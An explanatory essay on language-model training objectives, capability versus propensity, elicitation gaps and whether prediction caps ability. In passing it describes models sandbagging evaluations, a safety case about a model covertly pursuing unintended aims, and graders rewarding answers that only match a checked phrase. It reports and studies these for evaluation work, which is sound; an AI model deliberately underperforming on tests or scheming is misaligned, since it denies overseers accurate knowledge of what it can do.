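# What an AI System's Capabilities Reveal About Its Training Objective and Its Limits

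## Training objectives, capabilities and the inferences between them

Developers train a modern AI system rather than programming its skills by hand. They choose a training objective, a quantity that training pushes up or down, and let an automatic procedure adjust the system until that quantity improves. They then test the system to find out what it can do. Its skills can look very different from the task it was trained on. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, gains most of its knowledge by repeatedly guessing the next word of a text, yet the finished system can translate, write software and solve competition mathematics problems.

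People draw different conclusions from an AI system's training objective and its performance. Some hold that a system trained to guess words cannot reason. Others take strong performance as proof that the training went well, or weak performance as proof that the system is harmless. These arguments rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

### How developers train a language model

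A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) divides training into four stages. The longest is pretraining, in which the model works through billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then changes the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) so that it would have given that token a slightly higher probability.

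The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. At a single position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Over a text with $T$ predictions, the loss is the average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the token that actually followed the first $t$ tokens. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

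*Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the next word is "all", the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.44 \approx 0.82$. If it is "that", the loss is $-\ln 0.08 \approx 2.53$. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four words would have a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ whatever came next. Pretraining adjusts the weights a very large number of times to reduce this loss. For example, if the next word is "all" and an adjustment raises its probability from 0.44 to 0.60, the loss drops from 0.82 to 0.51.

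Grammar, arithmetic and knowledge of the world can all lower the loss because they help the model predict the next word, even though the formula contains no term for them. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model that has learned the square root of 4 can put more probability on "2" after the text "The square root of 4 is".

Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained to continue text. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation, because lists of exercises look like this, but it is useless as an answer.

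To get a model to give answers, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. In instruction tuning, the examples are instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, except that it counts only the tokens of the response.

The remaining two stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In preference alignment, people or other models pick the better of two answers, and the reward reflects those choices. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing the last line of a solution with the known result.

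So a finished assistant has been trained on several objectives in sequence, and "it only learned to predict the next word" is accurate only for a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that recent capability gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from making models and datasets bigger.

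### Capability, propensity and evaluation

A capability is something a model would reliably succeed at if its processing were directed at the task, whereas a propensity is what the model tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast in nearly the same words and adds that capabilities alone are not enough to predict behaviour. The "would" in the definition of capability needs some philosophical care.

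Capabilities and propensities also call for different mathematical models in testing. In the standard model from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, the chance of success on a test item is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$. Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. More ability therefore never lowers the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that propensities need a hill-shaped curve, because both too little and too much of a tendency can cause failure. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one, $\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$, and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1 midway between the limits $b_l$ and $b_u$.

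Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested six families of language models and predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. One of their items offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a probability of 50%, and 500 dollars with a probability of 1%. The expected values are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the second option is best. A very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, even if their arithmetic is perfect. Some wrong answers come from a tendency, so counting them as missing skill would be misleading.

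A learned goal is what a trained system's behaviour aims at. It may differ from the training objective. Evidence about it has to come from what the system tends to do, preferably in situations where different goals would lead to different actions.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks evaluations, which are systematic tests of a system, into parts. Several of these parts belong more to the test conditions than to the model, including the wording of the prompt, the tools available and the limit on how much text the model may produce. Elicitation is any procedure meant to make a model show a capability it already has, such as better prompts, repeated sampling, tools or light fine-tuning. Some safety researchers use the word more strictly. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, it means a procedure that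 puts an upper bound on how well the model might perform in deployment, which takes much more than getting one good performance from it.

### Two senses of a good objective

Someone who calls a training objective good may mean that it yields capable systems, or that it yields systems that pursue what their designers wanted. We call the first kind of objective productive and the second faithful. An objective with one of these properties does not necessarily have the other.

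An example from Jurafsky and Martin shows that a training objective can differ from what its designer wants. One published preference dataset includes the question of whether ketchup is a smoothie. The preferred answer states that in the US all processed foods that come in a bottle are called smoothies. This is false, but training rewards it because the rejected answer was "Yes." Jurafsky and Martin remark that many preferred answers in such datasets are poor, and that training on them still seems to help as long as each is better than the answer it was compared with. This is evidence that the objective is productive, but not that it gives a designer the truthful answers they wanted.

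In another of their examples, the prompt asks whether the government made up the moon landing and requires the response to contain one of three exact phrases: "My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe". An automatic checker checks only for the phrase, so a response that includes one earns the full reward even if it endorses the conspiracy theory. The model still gets useful practice in following formatting instructions.

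In both cases the fault lies in the objective, which is a poor proxy for what the designers wanted. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns a goal that fits its training data and then wrongly applies it in new situations, so faithfulness can fail even when the rewards contain no mistakes.

### Four inferences

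With these terms in place, the arguments come apart into four:

1. From objective to limits. Training asked the model only for X, so the model cannot do Y.
2. From capability to productivity. The model does Y well, so its objective is good at producing capable systems.
3. From capability to faithfulness. The model does Y well, so its objective made it pursue what its designers wanted.
4. From a failed test to a limit. The model failed at Y, so it cannot do Y.

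A hypothetical example helps keep them separate. A company has a language model that was pretrained on web text and fine-tuned to follow instructions. It gives the model 100 chemistry problems with numerical answers, so guessing would score close to zero. The model gets one attempt at each problem, has no calculator, and is told to reply with only the number. It solves 30 of the problems.

Training a model to predict words favours skill at chemistry, at least wherever chemistry appears in the text. If a textbook passage works through a problem and arrives at "18", a model that can follow the working might give that token a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11, while a model that cannot might give it 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. A sceptic who expected this result argues that the model was never going to manage chemistry, because predicting words is a different activity. That argument assumes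 either that skill at chemistry does not help with prediction or that training would not find the skill. The textbook example makes the first assumption hard to maintain, but it does not settle the second, which a more careful sceptic would rely on. The 30 correct answers also count against the blunt version of the claim, provided that the problems were new to the model. Jurafsky and Martin make the same proviso about test sets in general, since a developer who has trained on the questions learns little from the score.

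An engineer at the company instead concludes that next-word prediction is a good objective, because it produced a model that solves 30 hard problems. The result gives some support to the claim that the objective is productive, since with this much data and computing power it was evidently enough to solve 30. But it doesn't show how the objective ranks against others. If a rival objective yielded a model that solves 20, the gap might come from the objective or from something else. Jurafsky and Martin name model size, the amount of training data and computing power as the main determinants of a language model's performance, so the engineer would have to hold all three equal and test both models under the same conditions. Even then, a ten-point gap would be weak evidence, because with only 100 problems, the chance selection of problems gives each score a standard error of four or five points.

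Suppose the company improves the model until it solves 95 problems. This score doesn't show whether the model aims to give correct answers, as the company wanted, or whatever answers the grader will accept. On these problems the accepted answer is also the correct one, so a model with either aim would score 95. Because both hypotheses predict the score equally well, it doesn't change their relative odds. To distinguish them, the company would need problems on which the two aims lead to different answers, such as one whose answer key contains a mistake the model could detect. Another thousand ordinary problems would give a more precise estimate of the model's skill but wouldn't help identify its aim.

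After the original test, in which the model solved 30 problems and failed 70, a safety officer reports that it cannot solve problems of this sort. That may be true, but the failures could have other causes. The instruction to reply with only the number left the model no room to write out its working, and some of the problems may have involved toxic compounds, which the model tends to decline to discuss. Redwood Research's analysis adds that a model may be imitating a mediocre human solver, or sandbagging, which means doing badly on a particular test selectively and for reasons other than inability. If a colleague lets the same model, with its weights unchanged, show its working and use a calculator, and it solves 55, then the elicitation gap is at least 25 points. This gap is the difference between what the test measured and the best that anyone can get from the same model. It could be larger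 than 25 points, because nobody knows yet whether 55 is the model's best possible score.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes from gaps of this kind that a capability claim which omits the elicitation behind it "is really just a claim about a testing configuration." The officer could defend the narrower claim that the model solved 30 of 100 problems in one attempt each, without tools or visible working. Bengio and colleagues describe the opposite error, an "evaluation gap" in which results before release often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

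In conversation the four tend to support each other. The sceptic and the safety officer reach the same conclusion, and each is likely to cite the other, arguing that the model failed as one would expect of a word predictor and that it failed because it is a word predictor. If the colleague's 55 holds up, it undermines both arguments, and their agreement was worth less than it seemed. The engineer and the manager support each other in a similar way through the word "good".

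### Release decisions

Carro and colleagues note that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. The decision often rests on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines one that Google DeepMind wrote for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, covering the risk of severe harm from a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that such harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of what it is and its circumstances. It then argued from results on proxy tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of what was needed.

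The external review praises the argument for its clarity and observes that a claim of inability avoids the harder problem of proving alignment directly. Google DeepMind therefore did not have to show that its training objectives were faithful. However, the argument depends on inferring a limit on the model's abilities from its failure on tests. If better elicitation had brought out both abilities, the argument would have lost its support, whatever the model's aims.

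Governments have begun to write rules to address this weakness. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET called its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test, and to match the skill of people who might misuse the model. Its examples include changing the prompts, tools and scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it act and retry), allowing more computation per question, and fine-tuning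 the model before the test.

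## What it means to say that a model can do something

Rules that call for developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation assume that a model can have an ability without showing it. People can too, as when a pianist has no piano to play. It is less obvious what this means for a network of numbers that turns text into probabilities. What a model does in a test isn't enough to define what it can do, because it may succeed through a lucky guess or fail because it misunderstood the question.

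### Competence and performance

Linguists ran into the same difficulty with speech. Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, how they use it in actual situations. Recorded speech is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan, so it does not directly reflect what the speaker knows. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and someone who gets lost in a sentence with three nested clauses has usually reached the limit of their working memory, not of their grammatical knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that comparisons between humans and AI systems need the same distinction.

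The false-belief task is a well-studied example from child psychology. An experimenter tells a child that Maxi put his chocolate in the green cupboard and went out to play, and that his mother then moved it to the blue one. The experimenter then asks where Maxi will look for the chocolate. Children under four usually choose the blue cupboard, which suggests that they don't yet grasp that other people can believe something false. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a child may also fail such a test because she doesn't understand how the question is worded.

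Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues (2020), in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task*, tested an explanation of this kind on 62 three-year-olds. The children heard the same story and question from either an adult or a humanoid robot that the experimenters had introduced as ignorant and slow but trying to learn. Significantly more children passed with the robot. Baratgin and colleagues think that a small child takes the adult for a teacher who already knows the answer and is checking that the pupil followed the story, so the child says where the chocolate is. They think the child hears a real question about Maxi when it comes from a robot that knows nothing.

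This doesn't show that every three-year-old understands false beliefs. Other psychologists think that young children struggle to set aside what they know, and that could still be true of those who failed with the robot. But the question clearly causes some of the failures. Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True*, discuss why children who have mastered the task begin to fail control versions in which the character's belief is true. A missing skill is a poor explanation, and one proposal is that the question has become so trivial that the children suspect a trick.

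Language models, too, can do badly on a test because the question is badly put. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment by Hu and Frank on grammar. One method is to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply with the number of the better sentence. The other is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results, because a model can track agreement between subject and verb without being good at answering questions about it.

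Chomsky defines competence in terms of knowledge, so one could object that the distinction only makes sense for humans. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this objection by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. This is close to what evaluators mean by a capability.

Someone could abuse the distinction between competence and performance to excuse any failure. Firestone answers that a failure sometimes persists after the obstacles to performance are removed, which is evidence that the competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone reads an experiment on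 image-recognition networks in the same way. Nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Poor visual acuity, a restricted choice of answers and pictures chosen to suit humans could not explain the gap, so it was much more likely that those networks lacked the competence.

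### The conditional analysis

The conditional analysis of model abilities, a philosophical account from 2024, turns these ideas into a definition. It adapts an old proposal that people can do whatever they would succeed in doing if they tried. Its proponents want a definition of capability to meet three requirements.

One requirement for saying that a model has a capability is reliability. A program that picks every token at random has a tiny chance of printing a correct proof, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems. A capability should also stay the same when only the method of bringing it out changes, as competence does. Finally, coincidental successes shouldn't count. If a user tells a model to reply "85" to everything and then asks for 38 + 47, the correct reply is no evidence that the model can do arithmetic. Memorised answers and shortcuts are more realistic cases. BERT, an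 early language model, did well on tests of logical inference largely by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that reused enough of the premises' words, and it did worse on problems built to defeat those rules.

On the conditional analysis, a model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across questions: if being directed at X best explains the model's output, then the output succeeds at X. An evaluator can estimate this as a probability:

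$$\exists B:\quad P(\text{success at } X \mid \text{output directed at } X,\; B) \geq r$$

Here $B$ is a set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of sampling answers, and $r$ is the reliability the evaluator requires. Suppose a model is given 100 questions, declines 40, attempts 60 and gets 57 right. Its score is 57%, but the definition uses its success rate among attempts, which is 95%.

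Proponents use "directed at X" in place of "trying to do X" and define it with a two-part test. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't. If a model answers 85 to "What is 38 + 47?", an evaluator can replace 47 with 48, and can separately replace the plus sign with the word "plus". A model that is adding will change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second. A model told to say "85" will give the same answer even when the number changes. A model told to pick a random number between 80 and 90 will probably change its answer when only the wording changes. The test doesn't require a correct answer, so a model can count as trying to add even if it gets the sum wrong.

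To apply the definition, an evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and checks how often the rest succeed. The evaluator has to fix the test for trying in advance. Otherwise, the evaluator could dismiss every wrong answer as a non-attempt and conclude that any model can do any task.

The definition also explains why different interventions help. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt mostly makes a model more likely to attempt the intended task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Training a chatbot on human preferences makes it attempt harmful tasks far less often but, on this account, usually leaves the underlying capability unchanged. How often a model attempts a task is therefore a measure of its propensity.

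### Where the model ends

The definition needs a boundary between the model and its background conditions. The proponents draw it tightly. The model is only the mathematical function, fixed by the architecture and weights, that scores the possible next tokens. Everything else belongs to the conditions:

- the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the function sees it;
- the sampling procedure, which turns scores into an actual choice of token and may include drawing several answers and taking the most common one;
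- the prompt in which the evaluator wraps the question;
- filters, hidden instructions and any software that acts on the output.

If a company adds a filter that catches all hate speech before users see it, the product can no longer produce hate speech, but the model inside it still can. Similarly, a pianist on a train still knows how to play. Proponents of distinguishing general capabilities from deployment-specific ones accept both statements about the filtered product and its model. To assess a deployment-specific capability, the evaluator holds fixed whatever users can't change, such as the filter.

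They also admit that the boundary is largely a convention. If every evaluation holds some part of the surroundings fixed, that part can reasonably be treated as part of the model, and a sufficiently elaborate scaffold may amount to a new model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) instead attributes results to a configured system made up of the model, the software harness around it, its environment, and the person or institution that delegates the task. Changing the commands available to such a system can change its results even when the model's weights stay the same. Van Duijn and colleagues compare external storage to a notebook that, on one philosophical view, counts as part of a person's mind because they consult it so reliably.

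Which boundary to use depends on the decision. A hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant needs to know about the whole system. A developer who is about to publish a model's weights has to worry about the core function, since anyone who downloads the weights can build a different system around them.

### Food in the maze

Even with the boundary settled, an evaluator has to get the model to apply its abilities to the task. The blogger nostalgebraist (nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*) compared this to testing an animal. To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, a researcher puts food at the end, which gives the mouse a reason to use whatever skill it has. A prompt gives a text predictor no such reason, because the predictor learned to continue the writing of people who were often ignorant or careless.

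A model trained to predict text can know the right answer to a question and still get a much lower expected loss by giving that answer a low probability. Suppose a worksheet's author has so far got about 30% of the answers right, and the next answer is either the right one or one particular wrong one. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, its expected loss is $-(0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.7\ln 0.7) \approx 0.61$. If it uses its knowledge and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, its expected loss is $-(0.3\ln 0.9 + 0.7\ln 0.1) \approx 1.64$. The argument applies most directly to base models, because later training on good or verified answers favors correct answers more strongly.

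Nost coined the term "ecological evaluation" for a test with food in the maze. For a language model, the food is a training signal: the evaluator trains the model on the task itself, or builds it into a larger system that earns rewards by drawing on the model's skills. The evaluator can fine-tune all the weights, or freeze them and train only a small added part. Prompting, by contrast, tests together whether the model can guess what the evaluator wants and whether it can do it. A larger model may improve at both, and people then tend to attribute the whole gain to better ability at the task.

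Nost recounts an experiment by another blogger, janus, that shows how much this can matter. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 translated French better when its prompt contained solved examples. But janus found that many of the failures without examples weren't translations at all. GPT-3 had printed a blank line or repeated the French. The results suggested that when it did attempt a translation, it was about as accurate without examples as with them, so the examples had mainly made it clear that the task was translation, which GPT-3 could already do.

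The post also noted that GPT-3, when prompted, did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed or the extra size had helped very little, and nost wrote that nobody knew which. In a later note, nost withdrew that remark after learning of a method for training the prompt that made GPT-type models competitive with BERT models of similar size. Fine-tuning used more examples than prompting, though often not many more. It also raises the worry that the evaluator has taught the skill while testing for it, which experiments that separate elicitation from teaching address directly.

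### Five ways to get half the answers right

A bare score hides which of these things happened. To show this, nost lists five ways to get half of a mathematics test wrong:

1. The test-taker knows the techniques for half of the questions and is stumped by the rest. The score is then a fair measure of capability.
2. The test-taker can solve every question but gets tired or distracted. The capability to solve these problems is intact, and the failures show only that it doesn't survive a long test.
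3. The test-taker can solve every question but, half the time and for no discernible reason, doesn't.
4. The test-taker can solve every question but depends on the phrasing, so that "find X" works where "solve for X" fails. The capability is present, and anyone relying on it has to know which phrases work.
5. The test-taker is playing a student of unspecified ability. After one stray slip, it repeats the mistake wherever that student would. The score describes the character and says little about the actor.

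The third case is the hardest to classify. If the failures are non-attempts, they don't count under the conditional analysis, and the model has the capability. If they are real attempts, a single answer is only 50% reliable. But sampling is a background condition, so the evaluator may draw 15 answers to each question and keep the most common. If the wrong answers scatter over many values, the right one will nearly always be the most common, and the model still has the capability.

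Running the test once can't distinguish between the five explanations, but further tests can. Suppose the test has 100 questions and the evaluator asks the model each one ten times, in separate conversations. If the model lacks certain techniques, it will fail about 50 questions every time. If it fails at random half the time, the chance that it fails a given question ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so there will probably be no questions it always fails. If its performance drops over a long conversation, those failures should disappear, since each conversation contains only one question. Sensitivity to phrasing produces the same results as missing techniques unless the evaluator rewords the questions. To detect role-play, the evaluator can place the same question after a page of expert work and after a page of blunders, then compare the answers.

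According to nost, people make mistakes of the first two kinds, while language models constantly make the other three. After reading tens of thousands of samples, nost found it hard to credit any model with a definite capability and saw only different kinds of failure with different probabilities. This was an impression of models up to GPT-3, and it comes from a draft whose claims nost no longer fully endorsed when publishing it. It fits the conditional analysis better than it might seem to, because reliability comes in degrees and a model becomes more capable as its probability of failure falls.

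### Hard cases

A model that gives the correct five-token answer to a problem once in 1,000 tries does far better than chance, since picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce that answer about once in $3 \times 10^{23}$ tries. If the other 999 outputs were failed attempts, the model still can't reliably solve the problem in a single try. If they were refusals, the model succeeded on its only attempt, but the proponents warn against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

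*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) treats how often a model succeeds as logically secondary to whether it has the capability. That is reasonable if the question is what kind of processing a model can support and if luck and memorisation have been ruled out. It is less helpful to someone who needs a correct answer today. Yet a rare success can be made dependable. If a model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts on average, 3,000 independent samples will contain at least one correct answer with a probability of $1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%$, and a program that recognises correct answers can pick it out. Proponents of the conditional analysis also let the required reliability vary with the stakes, since some outputs are so harmful that even one is unacceptable.

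One odd prompt is enough to show that a model can do a task, because the definition requires only that the model succeed under some set of conditions. The prompt must work across many fresh questions, because a person who has tried thousands of prompts on the same 100 questions will find one that does well by luck. It also mustn't contain the answers. The two-part test doesn't handle this case well. Rewording the odd prompt shouldn't matter to the task, yet it changes the output, so on a strict reading the model was never trying. The sensible fix is to hold the odd phrase constant as a background condition and vary the rest.

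*Success only with a tool.* Millière and Rathkopf discuss puzzles that ask a model to complete a pattern of letters in a scrambled alphabet. Models did badly, and some researchers concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without running a program. If the capability in question is analogy, the program is like pen and paper, and a model that succeeds with it has the capability. If the capability is counting, success with the program doesn't show that the model has it, because the program did the counting. One check is to give the same tool to a much weaker model. If that model also succeeds, the success is mostly due to the tool.

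Some models succeed at a task only after light fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly speaking the successful model is a different one. Proponents of the conditional analysis still accept the result as indirect evidence about the original model, provided that the fine-tuning used very little computation compared with the original training. They suggest that the amount needed could measure how deeply a capability is buried. nost thinks that people who insist on the distinction between the two models worry too much. Adjusting only the bias terms, a small subset of the weights, brings much the same benefit as adjusting all the weights, which nost interprets as amplifying patterns the model could already recognise.

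### Objections to the definition

Proponents of a definition built on trying say they need only a thin notion of trying, in reply to the many people who will feel that a language model doesn't try to do anything and that the definition is therefore empty. In this thin sense, an output is directed at addition if addition predicts, better than rival explanations, how the output would change if the input did. A thermostat would pass a similar test for keeping a room warm.

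That reply works for simple cases, but others are harder. Imagine a model that adds each column correctly but never carries from the units, so that it answers 75 to 38 + 47. It gets 55% of two-digit sums right when the digits are random, and it passes both parts of the test for trying to add. Yet "adding without carrying" predicts its answers perfectly, so under the official definition the model was trying to do that, and none of its outputs count as attempts at addition. An evaluator could also tell the model to remember to carry, and if the errors disappear, the model could add all along.

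*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a more general version of the worry. Very different systems can produce the same outputs, so good output alone cannot establish human-like competence. Under the conditional analysis, behaviour alone still does not settle how a model produces its outputs, and evaluators may look inside the network. This is a serious problem for the claim that a model understands poetry as people do. It matters less when the question is whether a model can write working malware, because two mechanisms that give the same outputs on every relevant input are equally dangerous.

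Another difficulty arises when developers train a model so thoroughly that no prompt will ever make it attempt a certain task. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it has lost the ability. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a person would dance well if she tried but is too nervous to try. The usual amendment adds that some action leading to success must be practically available. For a language model, this means having a reasonable probability of producing the necessary text. The amended definition matches the intuition that the model has lost the ability. But the risk remains, because the capability may come back as soon as someone fine-tunes the weights, and because a model that never tries on a test may be sandbagging.

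The definition covers all sets of background conditions, so evaluators who choose different conditions can still disagree about whether a model has a capability. This answers the last objection, that the definition makes capability relative to those conditions and so rules out real disagreement. If one evaluator finds that a model fails with a terse prompt and another finds that it succeeds with a generous one, they have measured two performances, and the second shows that the model has the capability. The answer depends on the conditions only when someone asks about a particular deployment, where that dependence is desirable.

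However, this definition makes it hard to show that a model can't do something. An evaluator would have to rule out every set of conditions under which the model might reliably succeed, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas finding one such set is enough to show that it can.

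## What a training objective implies about a model's limits

Tests can rarely prove that a model can't do something, so it is tempting to infer its limits from its training instead. A base model learns to predict what people have written, which seems to imply that it can become as capable as those people, but no more so.

### Predicting people and being one

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "3127, 53, 59". Whoever made the list only had to multiply. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, and has to factor it to predict what comes next. If the primes have 100 digits, a model that can't factor the product must spread its probability over a vast number of candidates.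 Its total loss on the tokens of the first prime will exceed 200, while a model that could factor the product would have almost no loss.

Ordinary text contains milder cases in which prediction is harder than writing. A scientific paper reports how an experiment came out, and a news story reports events that nobody foresaw. People may spend hours revising a paragraph, but a model has to predict each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. A person can also make a mistake without knowing anything about it, while predicting the mistake requires knowing how that person tends to go wrong. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress playing a character who is more error-prone than she is.

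In all these cases the loss can keep falling after the model matches the writers' ability. The objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, so the argument for a ceiling fails. Yudkowsky went further, saying that the task is harder than being a human and that it would be surprising if GPTs came to think as people do.

One commenter on the post used chess to argue for the ceiling. A model trained only on human games would learn to predict Magnus Carlsen's moves, and the chess engine Stockfish would easily beat it because Stockfish is designed to win. Another commenter pointed out that texts often give the outcome before the events. If every game record began by naming the winner, a user could write that White wins and ask for the moves, and a good enough predictor might then play better than any human. The first commenter still expected the engine to get much more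 out of the same computing power. That may well be right, but an objective can be inefficient without imposing a ceiling.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that GPT is a predictor and that such models could far surpass people in the limit. But he argued that the loss alone doesn't determine how a model does its most useful thinking. The model might work out what will happen in order to predict what a person would write, or it might reach its conclusions by predicting the reasoning a person would write. One could test this by asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, then asking it to predict the step-by-step reasoning of a person trying to work out the outcome. If the reasoning leads to better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from steps it copied from people. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before models became good enough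 not to need those steps.

Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of a task means much when a model performs it imperfectly. Suppose you are playing rock-paper-scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player who chooses at random still wins a third of the time with no skill at cryptography.

Another critic in the discussion accepted that there is no human-level cap but called parts of the reasoning confused or wrong. The critic argued that human brains also try to predict what the senses will report next, and that doing so perfectly would mean understanding everything observable. Yudkowsky compares a perfect predictor of text with an ordinary, limited human. A real model has limited computation too, and would waste it by trying to predict random slips. The way to predict systematic errors with the least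 computation may be to go through the same faulty reasoning, in which case the model would think rather like the person. Yudkowsky later agreed that text prediction isn't the harder task if both are done perfectly, and said that he meant the post to rebut the idea that an imitator can't surpass its sources. That narrower argument succeeds, but we can't infer from it how capable any real model will become.

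### Whether falling loss brings intelligence

The essayist Gwern set out a more ambitious argument, the pretraining thesis, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Gwern measures a model's loss at predicting text in bits per character. A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People predicting text get close to 0.7.

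The last improvements in a language model's predictions hardly change its average loss. One of Gwern's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit here, or about 0.014 bits per character over 73 characters, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Keeping track of who is alive, or of where an argument is heading, lowers the average even less. According to the pretraining thesis, a model can only make these last improvements by understanding what it reads.

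nost, the blogger who wanted tests with food in the maze, broke the enthusiasts' case into four premises:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss simply by adding computing power and data.
2. The loss could keep falling until it reaches the entropy of text, the unpredictability that remains after a model has used every pattern.
3. A model that got that far would have a large share of all human abilities. It could write a textbook on an obscure branch of mathematics, for instance, or play every part in a debate between leading economists.
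4. As the loss falls, models become smarter fast enough for achievable increases in scale to matter.

nost accepted everything except the premise about speed. The rest of the argument could be true even if the next noticeable gain in intelligence required $10^{100}$ times as much computing power. The abilities people care about might also lie in a final sliver of loss that is too small to measure.

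Gwern had a similar doubt and called the thesis "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction". It seemed too much like a magic trick that produces intelligence out of information theory. Gwern worried that training might need more text than exists, or that models might spend all their capacity on facts and surface patterns. After GPT-3, Gwern accepted that the method worked in practice, largely because the model could pick up tasks from a few examples in a prompt. But nost thought this was weak evidence, since GPT-3 may have used the examples only to identify which task to do.

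nost also had a reason to expect gradual progress. Cross-entropy loss rewards a model more for repairing weaknesses than for perfecting strengths. Raising the probability of a true token from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss at that position by 0.69, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers it by only 0.01. A growing model should therefore become passable at everything before it excels at anything. OpenAI had suggested that models need about 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to grasp the order of the US presidents. When nost gave smaller GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates, the next name was often among their ten likeliest guesses, even when it wasn't the first.

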